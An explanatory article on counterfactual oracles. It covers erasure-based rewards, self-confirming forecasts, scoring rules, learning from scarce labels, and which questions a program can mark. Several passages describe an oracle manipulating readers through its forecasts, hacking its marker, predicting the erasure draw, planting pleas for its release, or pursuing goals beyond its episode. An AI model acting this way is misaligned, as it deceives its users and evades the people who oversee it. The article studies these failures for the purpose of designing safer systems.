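# What counterfactual oracles can still be used for once answers are erased

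## How an oracle is rewarded only when its answer is erased

In AI safety research, an oracle is an AI system meant only to answer questions, leaving people to decide what to do next. Researchers have discussed oracles for more than a decade as a cautious way to use very capable AI, since a system that only answers has fewer ways to do harm than one that trades, sends messages or runs machines. Stuart Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke proposed a version called the counterfactual oracle in 2017 and revised it in 2018. It gets a reward only in rare, randomly chosen episodes when nobody reads its answer and a program scores the answer against what happened. In all other episodes, people read the answer and the oracle gets no reward. This is meant to leave the oracle with nothing to gain from influencing its readers.

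### Forecasts that change what they forecast

A system that can only answer questions can still influence the world, because people act on what they read. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a respected oracle that predicts a company will go bankrupt within a week. Investors and other stakeholders who read this may lose confidence, and the company may fail for that reason alone. Forecasting next week's share price raises a milder form of the problem. Anyone who knows the forecast will trade on it, and the trading can spoil a forecast that would have been right if nobody had heard it.

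If the designers reward the oracle for accuracy, the bankruptcy forecast earns the full reward even if the company was sound, because the reward is the same whether a forecast came true because it was well founded or because people believed it. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* concludes more generally that this reward gives the oracle an incentive to push events towards whatever is easiest to predict. Doing so can be dangerous even when the forecast does not end up confirming itself.

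A self-confirming prediction is one that comes true because people read it. Armstrong's *Predicting perverse donors* shows how far such a prediction can drift from the underlying facts. A donor has already written a cheque for £1,000,000 but, before handing it over, asks the charity to predict the gift. Whatever sum the charity names, the donor tears up the cheque and writes one for a pound less. The only accurate prediction is £0. If the donor instead adds a pound, up to a ceiling of £2,000,000, the only accurate prediction is £2,000,000. The amount on the original cheque affects neither result.

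Armstrong grants that the donor example is contrived and that most real outcomes would shift only a little if a forecast became public. He worries more about forecasts that suggest a new course of action. If a business owner with a modest yearly profit reads a forecast of zero for next year, they may well give up and close the company, which makes the forecast true. He also imagines a profit forecast of £192,116,518,914.20, whose digits spell SUPERINT when split up and converted to letters. A reader who built a superintelligence in response might then earn exactly that sum. An oracle could produce such a number without any malice, just by trying to score well.

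Often several forecasts would confirm themselves, and which one an oracle gives then depends on how it is rewarded. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) describes a newspaper's AI that forecasts the chance of a run on a bank whose customers read the newspaper. Under the paper's formula for how the real chance responds to the published one, forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would each confirm themselves. The quadratic score, a common way of scoring such forecasts, is twice the probability that the forecast gave to what happened, minus the sum of the squares of all its probabilities. When this score is applied to the formula, the forecast with the highest average score, 0.892, is a certain run, which brings about a real chance of 94.6%. The 10% forecast, which would have been exactly right once published, averages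 0.82.

Heitzig (2026) identifies the same problem in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory*. He argues that the problem is agency rather than influence, since people consult an oracle in order to be influenced. Many different reports may each remain correct once announced, so whatever selects among them also selects an outcome.

### One episode, step by step

Armstrong and O'Rorke's remedy works on single episodes, each consisting of one question, its answer and, if the answer is erased, the scoring of that answer. For example, a trader might want to know the price of one share a week from now.

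The oracle writes its answer, say 100 dollars, into a store that nobody can open yet. A random device then makes a draw, which comes up as an erasure with a small probability ε, the erasure rate.

Most of the time the answer is not erased. The oracle gets zero reward, whatever it wrote, and the operators shut it down. The trader then opens the store and reads the answer. She may buy, sell, or tell her friends, which may move the price. None of this affects the oracle, because its reward is already settled and its episode is over.

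If the draw comes up as an erasure, no one sees the answer. After a week, the automatic marker, a program that can look up the closing price, compares that price with the stored answer and issues the reward. The episode ends only after that. During that week, the trader must not ask the same question again and read the second answer, because an oracle's forecast would then affect the price.

The draw determines whether people see the oracle's answer and may act on it, or never see it. The oracle is rewarded only if no one sees the answer, so it predicts what will happen if its answer goes unread.

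Everitt and colleagues describe a slightly different version. They flip the biased coin as soon as someone submits the question and call the two outcomes "read mode" and "reward mode". The marker gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. To check the incentives, they draw the set-up as a causal influence diagram, a graph in which arrows stand for causes and special symbols mark decisions and rewards. In such a graph, a system can have an incentive to control some part of the world only if a path of arrows leads from that part to the reward. For an ordinary oracle, arrows run from the answer to the state of the world and from there to the reward, so the oracle has both the incentive and the means to influence the world. In read mode the reward is always zero, which removes the arrows into it. In reward mode nobody reads the answer, which removes the arrow from the answer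 to the world. In both modes, then, the path from the answer through the world to the reward is broken.

### Why the true expectation earns the most

The diagram shows that manipulation does not pay. It does not show that honesty does, and for that the design needs a reward with the right shape. Write o for the oracle's answer, F for the price that the marker looks up, and E for the erasure. The reward is

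R = I_E · S(F, o)

where I_E equals 1 if the erasure happens and 0 if it does not, and S is a proper scoring rule. A proper scoring rule is a way of scoring forecasts under which the best expected score comes from reporting one's true expectation. Statisticians have studied such rules since Glenn Brier's work of 1950. For forecasts in the form of probabilities, Oesterheld and colleagues state the condition as follows: if q is what the forecaster believes, then reporting q must earn at least as much on average as reporting any other p. When every other report earns strictly less, the rule is strictly proper. The quadratic score meets that stricter condition. So does the logarithmic score, which pays the logarithm of the probability given to what happened and which, with its sign reversed, is the loss that developers minimise in training large language models.

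A share price is a number, and for numbers Armstrong and O'Rorke use the family

S_g(F, o) = g(o) + (F − o) · g′(o)

where g is any strictly convex function, meaning a curve that bends upwards everywhere, and g′ is its slope. The formula has a simple picture behind it. Draw the curve g, and draw the straight line that touches it at the point o. The score is the height of that line above the point F. Because the curve bends upwards, every such line lies below it except where they touch. If the price will on average be m, the highest line above m is therefore the one that touches the curve at m, and the best answer is o = m.

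With g(o) = o² the slope is 2o, and the score becomes o² + 2o(F − o), or 2oF − o². Let m stand for E(F|E), the expected price given that the erasure happens. The expected reward for answering o is then

ε · (2om − o²) = ε · (m² − (m − o)²)

The oracle can't affect the first term inside the last bracket, and the second is the squared distance between its answer and m, so the expected reward is highest at o = m. If m is 100, an answer of 100 earns an average of 10,000 points when the answer is erased, and answers of 90 or 110 earn 9,900. If one answer in a hundred is erased, those averages fall to 100 and 99 across all episodes. The erasure rate changes the size of the expected reward but not which answer maximizes it.

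All of this depends on m being fixed. It is fixed because nobody reads o when it is erased, so the price behaves the same way whether o is 90, 110 or a message to the trader. The probability ε is also fixed, as long as the answer doesn't affect the draw.

The argument fails without erasure. Suppose the designers let everyone read the forecast and then reward it by the same rule. Suppose also that readers move the price partway towards the forecast, so that the price averages 80 plus a fifth of the forecast. A forecast of 100 would then produce an average price of exactly 100.

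| Answer | Average score, marked after erasure | Average price if people read the answer | Average score, marked after reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 9,900 | 98 | 9,540 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 110 | 9,900 | 102 | 10,340 |
| 133 | 8,911 | 106.6 | 10,667 |
| 150 | 7,500 | 110 | 10,500 |

When people read the oracle's answer, it earns the most reward by answering about $133. That answer is off by more than $26 and moves the price by nearly $7. The rule happens to give more reward when the price is high. This is harmless if the answer can't affect the price, but otherwise it gives the oracle an incentive to raise the price.

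A better scoring rule would only partly fix this. Squared error, which subtracts (F − o)² points from the oracle's score, would lead it to choose 100 in this example. But squared error also penalizes any scatter in the price, so an oracle whose words could calm or freeze the market would gain by doing so. Oesterheld and colleagues show that the problem is general. For any strictly proper scoring rule, there are situations in which exactly one forecast confirms itself but another scores higher, and under fairly mild assumptions about how the world responds, the highest-scoring forecast is almost never self-confirming. In their simulations with the quadratic score, errors above 5 to 10% were common. They find rules that keep the error arbitrarily small when there are only two possible outcomes and the forecast's influence is bounded, but they prove that no rule can do this with more than two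 outcomes. Proper scoring rules assume that forecasts don't affect outcomes, and erasure makes this true in the episodes where the oracle is rewarded.

### What the design takes for granted

The derivation needs a marker that no answer can manipulate. Wei Dai (2019), in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, initially argued that such a marker was feasible because it only has to compute a simple distance between a stored answer and a recorded outcome. Alex Turner objected in the comments that a physical machine does the computing, and that trying to make it very hard to hack brings back the old problem of keeping a dangerous system in a box. Dai later noted that he had changed his mind. The discussion arrived at the more awkward requirement that training produce a system that reduces its true error while acting as if it had no influence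 on the outcome, even if it found a way to have some. It is easiest to accept that the marker can't be manipulated when marking means subtracting one number from another, as with a share price, and the systems are not much cleverer than the people who built the marker. Turner's objection seems to stand for systems that are far cleverer than those people.

The oracle must not be able to predict the draw. Every possible answer earns zero reward if it is read, so that branch gives the oracle no reason to prefer a true answer to a false one. The trader gets an honest forecast only because the oracle had to write it before the draw, without knowing which branch would follow. An oracle that could foresee the draw could answer well in the episodes where its answer would be erased and scored, and arbitrarily in the rest, without losing any reward. An oracle that could affect the draw would have a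 reason to make erasures more frequent, since it expects to earn points from each one under the score above.

The remaining premise is that the oracle's objective ends with the episode. Shutting the oracle down before anyone reads the answer helps enforce this, because the reward is final by then. But an oracle that valued later rewards could put a plea for its release into every answer, since most answers do get read. A commenter in the discussion thread *problems with counterfactual oracles* argued that even a shutdown might not help, because an intelligent enough system would expect a near-copy of itself to face a similar question soon and might try to escape on the copy's behalf. The reply was that designers choose the objective and can confine it to the current step. That works if they can write the objective down. They have less control over an objective that comes from training, and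 Dai lists as an unsolved problem that training may produce a system that pursues something other than accuracy in the current episode.

Even if all its assumptions hold, the design removes the reward for manipulative text but doesn't block it. An oracle might also produce a dangerous message by accident, according to the same thread. One participant judged the chance infinitesimal because nothing pushes the oracle toward such a message, and that is hard to dispute for a sensible forecaster of share prices.

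### The contest for good questions

Armstrong and O'Rorke's paper also describes a low-bandwidth oracle, which can only choose from a short list of answers that people do read. Its answers can still be self-confirming, but a list with only a few harmless entries leaves little room for manipulation.

Both designs limit what people can ask, and in 2019 Armstrong offered 1,000 dollars for good questions to put to them. The prizes were 350 dollars for the best question to a counterfactual oracle, 350 dollars for the best question to a low-bandwidth oracle, and 300 dollars for interesting ideas that did not quite work. Entrants could publicly post as many entries as they liked by 31 August. Each entry had to name the design it was for, and Armstrong later asked entrants to specify the episode length and how to work out the result as well. The oracle could run only once per episode and had to receive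 its reward before the episode ended. Entrants who wanted to use several oracles on one problem had to explain why that would be safe.

*Results of $1,000 Oracle contest!* announced the winners almost a year later, in 2020. Dai won the counterfactual oracle prize for proposals to have the oracle report what people would have achieved had they done a piece of work themselves. He shared the low-bandwidth prize with William_S. The largest of the smaller awards, $150, went to cousin_it for finding a flaw that arises when several oracles predict overlapping periods.

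The entrants were working around three limitations of erasure. The oracle is rewarded only for the few erased answers, so it has little to learn from. A program has to score those answers, which excludes any question whose answer only a person could judge. And the answers people do read describe what would have happened if nobody had read them.

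## Learning from the few answers that are erased

If an oracle already knows how to earn its reward, erasing one answer in a million is enough, because the erasure rate ε doesn't change which answer earns the most. People could then read practically every answer. But that rate is too low for an oracle that still has to learn how to earn its reward.

### What a tiny erasure rate assumes

*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) assumes an oracle of arbitrary intelligence, because a solution to the hardest case should also cover the easier ones. Such an oracle understands the reward formula, has a good model of the world and works out which answer earns the most reward. It also values only the current episode. In the discussion under *oracle paper*, the post that announced the design, Armstrong thought this was possible in theory because people give the oracle its utility function.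 An ideal agent of this kind needs no practice, and any erasure probability ε above zero gives it a reason to answer well.

Even then ε can be too small, because the oracle predicts what happens when its answer is erased, and that depends on how people react to the erasure. *humans get different counterfactuals* describes two reactions that could spoil the prediction. People might conclude from such an improbable event that all their models are wrong and start behaving wildly, or they might shrug it off as an embarrassment and turn to the AI anyway. An office that asks 100 questions a day at ε = 1% loses about one answer a day, and its staff will soon treat this as routine. At ε = one in a million, they would see an erasure about once in 27 years, and the oracle would be predicting how people behave on a very unusual day.

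The same difficulty arises if the oracle assumes that all its later answers will go unread too. A reader of *oracle paper* suggested this assumption so that nobody would have to stop the users from asking again. Armstrong answered that the oracle's forecasts would then describe an extremely improbable run of erasures, with some very frustrated users. If each answer has a 1% chance of being erased, the chance of three erasures in a row is one in a million.

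The number of erasures matters much more for a trained model than for the ideal agent. Developers can't make a neural network pursue an objective just by specifying it. They start with a model that answers badly and adjust its parameters a little after each score, and only erased answers get scores.

### The price of a label

In machine learning, a training example's label is its correct answer. Here that is the outcome the automatic marker looks up, such as the closing price. If people ask N questions, they get about εN labels and can read about (1 − ε)N answers. When ε is 1%, they read about 99 answers for every label.

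How many labels are enough depends on the job. A modest one is to check whether the events that the oracle rates at 50% really happen half the time. Over n such events, the observed share scatters around the true rate with a standard error of √(0.25/n). For a 95% margin of 5 percentage points, n has to be

1.96² × 0.25 / 0.05² ≈ 384

or roughly 400. The table shows what 400 labels take at different erasure rates. The last column assumes 100 questions a day, each settled 90 days after someone asks it.

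| Erasure rate | Questions needed for 400 labels | Answers people can read | Time until the last label arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 40,000,000 | 39,999,600 | about 1,095 years |
| 0.1% | 400,000 | 399,600 | about 11 years |
| 1% | 40,000 | 39,600 | 490 days |
| 5% | 8,000 | 7,600 | 170 days |
| 10% | 4,000 | 3,600 | 130 days |
| 50% | 800 | 400 | 98 days |

The top row uses a rate that Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who worked out a close relative of the counterfactual oracle, suggests in Arbital's *Human in counterfactual loop*. He describes a system that consults a person only when a biased coin comes up heads, with a probability of, say, 0.001%. That may suit software that makes millions of small decisions a day, but it is far too low for an oracle that answers a hundred questions a day.

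Four hundred labels are enough to check only one level of probability. Checking nine levels, from 10% to 90%, with the same margin of error takes about 2,500 labels, or 250,000 questions at ε = 1%. Narrowing the margin to one point at the 50% level alone takes 9,604 labels, or nearly a million questions.

Checking an oracle is also easier than teaching one. In a small experiment, Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a network with a single hidden layer of 128 neurons to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. Each company's profit was fixed whenever nobody read the forecast, so the task amounts to memorizing 26 numbers. They plotted the error against the number of erased episodes, marking the curve every 500 episodes. At an erasure rate of 1%, getting from one mark to the next would take 50,000 questions.

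Raising ε shortens only the time spent collecting labels. In the table, going from 1% to 10% cuts collection from 400 days to 40, but the last question still takes 90 days to settle. The labels are also always 90 days old, so the oracle learns from questions that people asked three months ago. Meanwhile, nobody may ask the oracle an erased question again until the marker has dealt with it, and erasures affect urgent questions as often as idle ones. With 100 questions a day, about 90 questions are off limits at any time when ε is 1%, and about 900 when it is 10%.

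Some labels also cost money. *Contest*, the post that opened Armstrong's competition, gives the example of choosing between teams that want funding. The users commit that, if they don't see the answer, they will pick two teams at random, fund both for a year and compare the results. Each label then costs two team-years of funding, whatever ε is, and arrives a year later. If ε is higher, users pay this cost more often for the same number of answers.

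A crude model shows where the best rate lies. Suppose that an answer from an oracle trained on n labels is worth 1 − 100/n, so that it is worth nothing after 100 labels, half its full value after 200 and 90% after 1,000. Ignore the fact that the early answers come from a less experienced oracle. The total worth of the answers people read is

(1 − ε)N · (1 − 100/(εN))

which is highest at ε = √(100/N). With 10,000 questions the best rate is 10%, and the answers have a total worth of 8,100. At 5% or 20% the total falls to 7,600. With a million questions the best rate is 1%. A rate of 0.001% would be best only for someone with a trillion questions to ask. The constant of 100 is invented, and a better-prepared oracle would have a smaller one. But in any model of this shape the best rate falls with the square root of the number of questions, so an oracle for occasional use needs a far higher rate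 than one in constant use.

### Trazzi's objection and the replies to it

Michaël Trazzi, who took part in the early online discussion of the design, objected that an oracle which must learn from its own record of questions, answers and rewards may learn extremely slowly or not at all. While it learns, its answers are close to random, and people read nearly all of them. If ε is as small as the chance of producing a harmful message by accident, the oracle might produce one before it has learned anything useful. At ε = 1%, 99 of every 100 records show a reward of zero whether the answer was good or bad, and he also thought these zeros were worse than useless.

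The harm done by the zero rewards from read episodes depends on the learning method. Suppose a share always closes at exactly 100 dollars, and a learner tries each answer many times and averages the rewards without knowing which episodes ended in erasure. Under the score from the share-price example at ε = 1%, an answer of 100 averages only one point more than an answer of 90. This difference is easily hidden if the worse answer happens to be erased more often. The learner would need about 7.8 million tries of each answer before the gap reached two standard errors. If it ignored the read episodes, it could tell which answer was better after one erasure of each, which takes about 100 tries per answer.

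Changing the score causes a different problem. Armstrong and O'Rourke mention the squared-error rule, −(F − o)², which differs from the score above only by a term that the oracle can't influence. An ideal agent treats the two as the same. But for a learner that averages its scores, an episode in which the answer is read now scores zero, the same as a perfect forecast. Real prices scatter, so even the best forecast loses points whenever the marker scores it, and answers that the marker has never scored end up with the best averages.

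According to Trazzi, Armstrong thought that a zero reward meant no learning, or at worst slower learning. That is true of some methods. REINFORCE, one of the simplest methods of reinforcement learning, makes an answer more likely in proportion to the reward that followed, so a reward of zero changes nothing. In practice, developers usually subtract a running average of past rewards to steady learning. If that average is above zero, an answer that is read, and so gets zero reward, becomes a little less likely, however good it was. These changes cancel out over many episodes, so they add noise without teaching a wrong answer, but noise does more harm when labels are scarce.

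The simplest fix is to skip the update after an episode in which the answer is read. Trazzi agreed that this solves the problem of the zeros. Armstrong and O'Rourke's experiment already worked this way, since their network received no feedback from episodes without an erasure. Skipping doesn't add any labels, though, so the arithmetic in the table doesn't change.

The developers can also train the oracle before anyone relies on it, using past questions with recorded outcomes, and use the erasures to keep it up to date. Trazzi accepted this too, while remarking that training a system before using it is hardly a new idea. Training first deals with the near-random early answers, and the few labels from erasures then only have to correct a competent forecaster.

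*Underspecification of Oracle AI* points out, however, that several ways of answering past questions can fit the historical record equally well, because no answer could have influenced events that were already over. One oracle might report the chance that a sound company fails if nobody reads the forecast, say 2%. Another might report 90%, because publishing that figure would raise the chance of failure to 90%. The two would agree on old cases. The paper calls an oracle "consequence-blind" if it has no incentive to manipulate the world and "consequence-aware" if it does.

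An erased live question can distinguish between these oracles, which no amount of historical data can do. If the company survives, the quadratic score gives the 2% forecast 0.999 and the 90% forecast −0.62, so a single erasure produces a strong correction. But the correction will probably come too late to stop the first damaging forecast, which reaches readers 99 times in 100 at ε = 1%.

Armstrong and O'Rourke also allow several questions to share one erasure, with the reward

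R = I_E · (S(F₁, o₁) + S(F₂, o₂) + … + S(F_m, o_m))

This leaves the number of labels per question unchanged, since a fraction ε of all questions still gets the marker, but it helps when most of the questions are there only for training. Suppose someone wants a forecast for one share and adds 99 others that nobody cares about. Each erasure then yields 100 labels and loses one wanted answer, so 400 labels take 4 erasures, or about 400 episodes instead of 40,000.

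Shares tend to rise and fall together, so bundling questions about them helps less. If the forecast errors within a bundle have a correlation of 0.2, then 100 labels carry about as much information as 5 independent ones, and the same check takes about 83 erasures and 8,300 episodes. That is still far fewer than it would take without the extra questions. The extra questions also have to resemble the one that matters, because practice at predicting share prices may not help much with predicting elections.

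### Dai's translation into supervised learning

*Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* recasts the design so that the zeros never arise. In supervised learning, a model gives an answer, a program measures its distance from the correct one, and training adjusts the model to shrink that distance. In reinforcement learning, the model receives only a score for its answer. Dai claims that, in machine-learning terms, a counterfactual oracle is a supervised learner with some unusual precautions. Armstrong's erasure then amounts to choosing that episode as a training example, and episodes whose answers are read aren't used for training.

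The oracle must have no causal influence on the labels. People may see the question, and may even work on it to produce the label, as long as they don't see the oracle's answer.

Because of this condition, the operators can't train on the other 99% of episodes, in which the answer is read. They learn the closing price in those episodes too, but traders have already read the answer and may have moved the price by acting on it. Training on those prices teaches the oracle to match what happens after publication, which brings back self-confirming predictions.

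A commenter on the same post pointed out that other people's oracles can break the condition too. For example, two banks might each run a counterfactual oracle on the same market, with separate random draws at ε = 1%. When the first bank's answer is erased, the second bank still reads its own 99 times out of 100 and trades on it. Nearly all of the first oracle's labels then come from a market that the second has influenced. The commenter argued that the two oracles would eventually learn manipulative predictions from each other. The banks could avoid this by sharing one draw, but they would have to know about each other and cooperate.

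Dai's oracle also learns online, meaning it keeps learning while in use. It can therefore adjust when the world changes, for instance when a new regulation alters how companies report their profits. Dai warns that a system built with the techniques of the time might perform very badly while it is still adjusting, possibly in harmful ways. That period could last months. With one label a day and a delay of 90 days, the oracle gets its first label from the new conditions after three months, and has about thirty a month later.

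### Christiano's guarantee

Dai's last precaution is to choose the training episodes at random, for a reason Christiano gives in Arbital's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*. Developers usually train a system on labelled examples and then put it to use. This can go wrong because the world changes and no longer matches the examples, or because the examples contain accidental patterns that don't hold elsewhere. Christiano proposes drawing the training examples at random from the cases in which the system is in use, and only after it has decided what to do. If the system can't predict the draw, the training cases can't differ noticeably from the rest, so a learner that behaves well on the training cases must also behave well on the others.

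For the oracle, let B stand for a bad answer, however one defines it. The draw E is independent of the question and of the answer, so

P(B | E) = P(B | not E) = P(B)

and the share of bad answers among the erased ones estimates the share among those that people read.

The guarantee requires every question to have some chance of erasure. If the operators never erase questions that the marker can't score, an oracle that recognizes such a question can predict that people will read its answer, and the guarantee doesn't cover that answer. The random draw that decides whether to erase an answer must come after the oracle gives it, and the oracle must be unable to predict the result. The oracle must also do well on the erased questions, which in practice means it has had enough of them to learn from. Its performance must be judged on the answer alone, because reading an answer can change what happens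 next.

Christiano's guarantee also covers only the rate of bad answers, so it is more limited than his wording suggests. If the marker has scored 400 answers and found none of them bad, the 95% upper bound on the true rate is about 3/400, or 0.75%. At ε = 1%, people have read about 39,600 other answers by then, and nearly 300 of those could be bad, consistent with that record. That is tolerable for share prices, but a clean record on erased questions is much less reassuring if a single bad answer could do lasting harm.

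Christiano thinks the full procedure is usually overkill, and he would be surprised if researchers ever needed a cryptographically secure random number generator to choose their training cases. He values the procedure because it shows that a fairly efficient and very robust solution exists, so people can expect to find some workable method even for very capable systems. He is also more optimistic than Trazzi about how many labels are needed. He argues that a sophisticated learner that combines a few labelled cases with many unlabelled ones should need about as much data as one that uses no labels. This is plausible for a system that already understands markets or elections from other sources and mainly has to learn what people want from it. It doesn't reduce the number of answers needed to check that system, because the figure of 384 depends only on the margin of error.

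### Whether training produces an oracle that cares only about the current episode

Armstrong could assume that his ideal agent values nothing beyond the episode, but a trained model may have aims that its developers didn't choose. An oracle that also aimed for high scores next month could use this week's answers to make next month's questions easier.

Some training methods would favour that. A commenter called Ofer gave an example in the discussion of Dai's post. Suppose a model's parameters become completely random whenever it fails an episode and stay the same whenever it succeeds. After a very long run, the surviving model will be one that acts to succeed in all later episodes. Christiano replied that such a method isn't really episodic, because it selects for total performance and ignores the boundaries between episodes. Ofer later withdrew the argument for common practical methods, though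 he thought it might still hold for evolutionary algorithms.

Christiano's own test is whether the training method makes a model with the suspect property more likely to emerge. Ofer's method clearly does, since any model that lasts must have the property. Christiano saw no obvious way for ordinary reinforcement learning to do this, and he said researchers know that most methods in use converge, at least roughly, on the best reward per episode. Dai made a similar point about gradient descent, the standard way of adjusting a network's parameters. Each adjustment reduces the error in the current episode, so it should push the model away from any habit that sacrifices accuracy now for an advantage later.

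Evan Hubinger, another AI safety researcher, put methods that explicitly reward performance across episodes in a separate class, because there the developers chose the wrong objective. But he found it quite plausible that ordinary training would produce far-sighted models too. A model that cares about consequences in general may be simpler than one that stops caring at a boundary, and training may favour the simpler model. Dai doubted this, because a model presumably has some parameters that control how far ahead it looks, and training would keep turning them down. Hubinger answered that developers set a discount for later steps within an episode and none between episodes. In the real world the end of an episode is blurred, and a model might naturally go on applying its usual discount past it.

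Dai then observed that an oracle trained by supervised learning needn't have any steps within an episode. It reads a question and writes an answer, so it has no discount to extend. For an oracle trained from scratch on single forecasts, this looks like the better argument. It is weaker for a general-purpose model that developers have also trained on long, multi-step tasks, because that model may have kept the habit of looking ahead. The exchange took place in 2019 and included no experiments. A direct test would give a trained oracle a series of linked questions, in which a slightly wrong answer today makes tomorrow's question easier, and check whether it gives the wrong answer.

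Caring only about the current episode may not be enough either. A commenter on *oracle paper* imagined a superintelligent oracle that treats its own choices as evidence about what similar oracles have already done. If it writes a plea for release, it may conclude that earlier oracles probably wrote one too, and that one of them may already be free and about to release it before its shutdown. This reasoning doesn't require it to value a later episode. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* therefore asks for more than a focus on the current episode. A consequence-blind oracle must ignore both what its choice suggests about the choices of others and its influence on the people who read its answer. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their causal diagrams likewise describe only agents that reason about what their actions cause.

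If training does produce an oracle with longer-term aims, a higher erasure rate means it loses more points, on average, by distorting its answers to pursue them. Under the score in the share-price example, an answer that is wrong by 10 dollars loses 100 points if it is erased and scored, and none if people read it. At an erasure rate of ε = 1%, the oracle gains from distorting its answer if each reading brings it more than about one point's worth of later advantage. That threshold rises to about 11 points at 10% and 100 points at 50%. Operators who aren't sure that the oracle is short-sighted therefore have a reason to erase more often, besides the need for labels.

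## Which questions can be marked without a human reader

Erasing more answers only helps if the automatic marker can score them. It can easily score a predicted share price, but most of what people would like to ask a very capable system is harder to score. If no program can distinguish good answers from bad ones, the oracle has no incentive to give good ones.

### Four tests

Armstrong and O'Rourke restrict users to questions that they can specify completely, so that the marker can judge an answer on its own from a source that the users chose beforehand. The marker has to finish before the episode ends, and the operators have to trust the result. A question is therefore markable if

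- its wording settles what would count as each possible outcome,
- a source named in advance records the outcome,
- the outcome arrives before the episode ends, whichever way it turns out, and
- the marker is simple enough to trust.

In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) used language models to write forecasting questions that come close to this. One asks who will be the new prime minister of Ukraine by 17 July 2025. It specifies a source (the parliament's official announcement), a date (the day of the vote) and an answer format (the full name, as in the announcement). It is less clear whether the question passes the last test. The right answer was Yulia Svyrydenko, and a program that compares names letter by letter would reject "Svyrydenko" alone. A program that accepted the surname would need rules for matching names, which would make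 it more complicated and harder to trust.

People may still produce the outcome, as Dai noted, so long as they haven't seen the oracle's answer. A doctor can examine patients, or a referee can decide who won, and record the result. The marker then only has to compare the oracle's answer with that result, so no person judges the answer.

### Prices and tournament questions

Share prices meet every condition, and researchers already use them as labels. In *Can Language Models Learn to Forecast Stock Prices?* (2026), researchers trained language models to look up the market data and news available on a past date and predict a share's return. The last training label dates from December 2023 and the first test question from May 2025. Their final model, with 30 billion parameters, forecast better than every frontier model they tested.

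An entrant in Armstrong's contest suggested using questions from Metaculus, a website where people compete to forecast public events. The oracle would receive all the questions due to resolve before some date, and its score would be the points it would have earned on the site. The marker would only have to look up how the site resolved each question. However, Metaculus has had to annul about 8% of its questions because they didn't resolve properly, according to Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*. An annulled question uses up an erasure without producing a label, so at that rate 400 labels take about 435 erasures.

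A question's outcome must be known before the oracle's episode ends, whichever way it turns out. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) examines sets of past questions used to test forecasting models. One set asked whether Sudan would experience a civil war before 2036. A war could settle the question years early, but the answer can't be confirmed as no until 2036. If an oracle's episodes last a year, its answer to such a question will be scored only if war has broken out by then. An oracle that puts the chance of war at 5% would then get its best expected score by answering 100%. In that set, at least 3.8% of the questions had resolved early in this way, and in another at least 10% were trivial to answer for anyone who knew that they had already resolved. The paper proposes that test sets keep only questions whose every possible outcome can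 be verified in time. The same rule suits the oracle, and would allow a question such as "Will a civil war begin within the next year?"

### Proofs and old data

Another entrant proposed asking the counterfactual oracle to prove an important theorem, perhaps one of the Millennium Prize problems, in the formal language of a theorem prover, whose checker verifies every step mechanically. The oracle would lose one point if the checker rejected the proof and nothing if it accepted it.

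Asking for a machine-checkable proof passes all four tests and doesn't require erasing any answers. Reading a proof can't change whether it is valid, so the answer isn't limited to a world in which nobody reads it. For every question, the operators can run the checker, settle the reward and shut down the oracle before anyone reads the proof. The oracle therefore gets 400 labels from 400 questions, where an erasure rate of 1% would give it about four.

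A formal proof is scored all or nothing, so every failed attempt at an open problem gets the same score, and an oracle that can't yet prove the theorem learns nothing from them. It would have to start on easier theorems. The checker also confirms only that the proof establishes the formal statement, so people have to make sure that the statement means what they intended. A valid proof could still carry a remark aimed at its readers. The oracle would gain nothing by adding one, which is also all that erasure guarantees.

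The same reasoning covers programs scored on old data. Another contest entry describes a case in which researchers treated 100 mice that had various cancers and recorded how long each one lived, all five years earlier. The oracle would write a program that estimates a mouse's survival from a plain-language description of the mouse, its cancer and its treatment. An automatic checker would run the program on the 100 mice and compare its estimates with the recorded survival times. The entry limited this check to episodes in which nobody would see the answer. That wasted labels, because no reader can change how long those mice lived. The operators could check every program and release it afterwards.

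A program that does well on the old data may still fail on the next mouse. If the oracle has seen the records, it could write a program that merely lists the 100 results, which would score perfectly and be useless. So the researchers need to have kept the results out of the oracle's training, which is hard if they published them. A hundred mice also give only a rough measure of accuracy. If a program's errors have a standard deviation of 30 days, its average error on these mice could easily differ from its true average error by up to about 6 days.

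### Letting AI agents resolve the questions

Most questions about public events can't be marked with a price feed or proof checker, so someone has to find out what happened. Bosse and colleagues at the forecasting company FutureSearch had AI agents both write the questions and find out what happened.

In the autumn of 2025, agents with web access drafted 14,073 questions from 2,500 pieces of text, mostly news articles. Other agents graded each question for quality, ambiguity and whether an agent could resolve it, and only questions with the top grade on all three went forward. Removing duplicates left 1,499 questions, about 11% of those drafted. Forecasters hired to review 149 of them still judged about 8% ambiguous or otherwise flawed. In January 2026, three agents looked up each outcome, and a fourth, running on a different model, decided the 131 questions where the three disagreed.

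An expert then resolved a random 100 questions by hand, taking 13 minutes on each. The agents had made four mistakes. They had marked one yes as a no and one no as a yes, and had resolved two questions that they should have annulled. From this Bosse and colleagues estimate an error rate of 4.9%, with a 95% interval from 1.6% to 9.8%. The 400 labels of the earlier example would take about 87 hours by hand, so agents save a lot of labour with a modest loss of accuracy.

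Even a small error rate matters for rare events. Suppose the marker reverses the outcome at random in 2% of cases, as it did with two of the 100 questions. An event with a true chance p then appears in the record with the chance

0.98p + 0.02(1 − p)

and a proper scoring rule rewards the oracle for reporting this figure instead of p. A true 50% stays at 50%, and 10% becomes 11.6%. But 1% becomes about 3%, and one in a thousand becomes 2.1%, which is twenty times too high. Forecasts of rare disasters would therefore be badly inflated even if the oracle did everything right.

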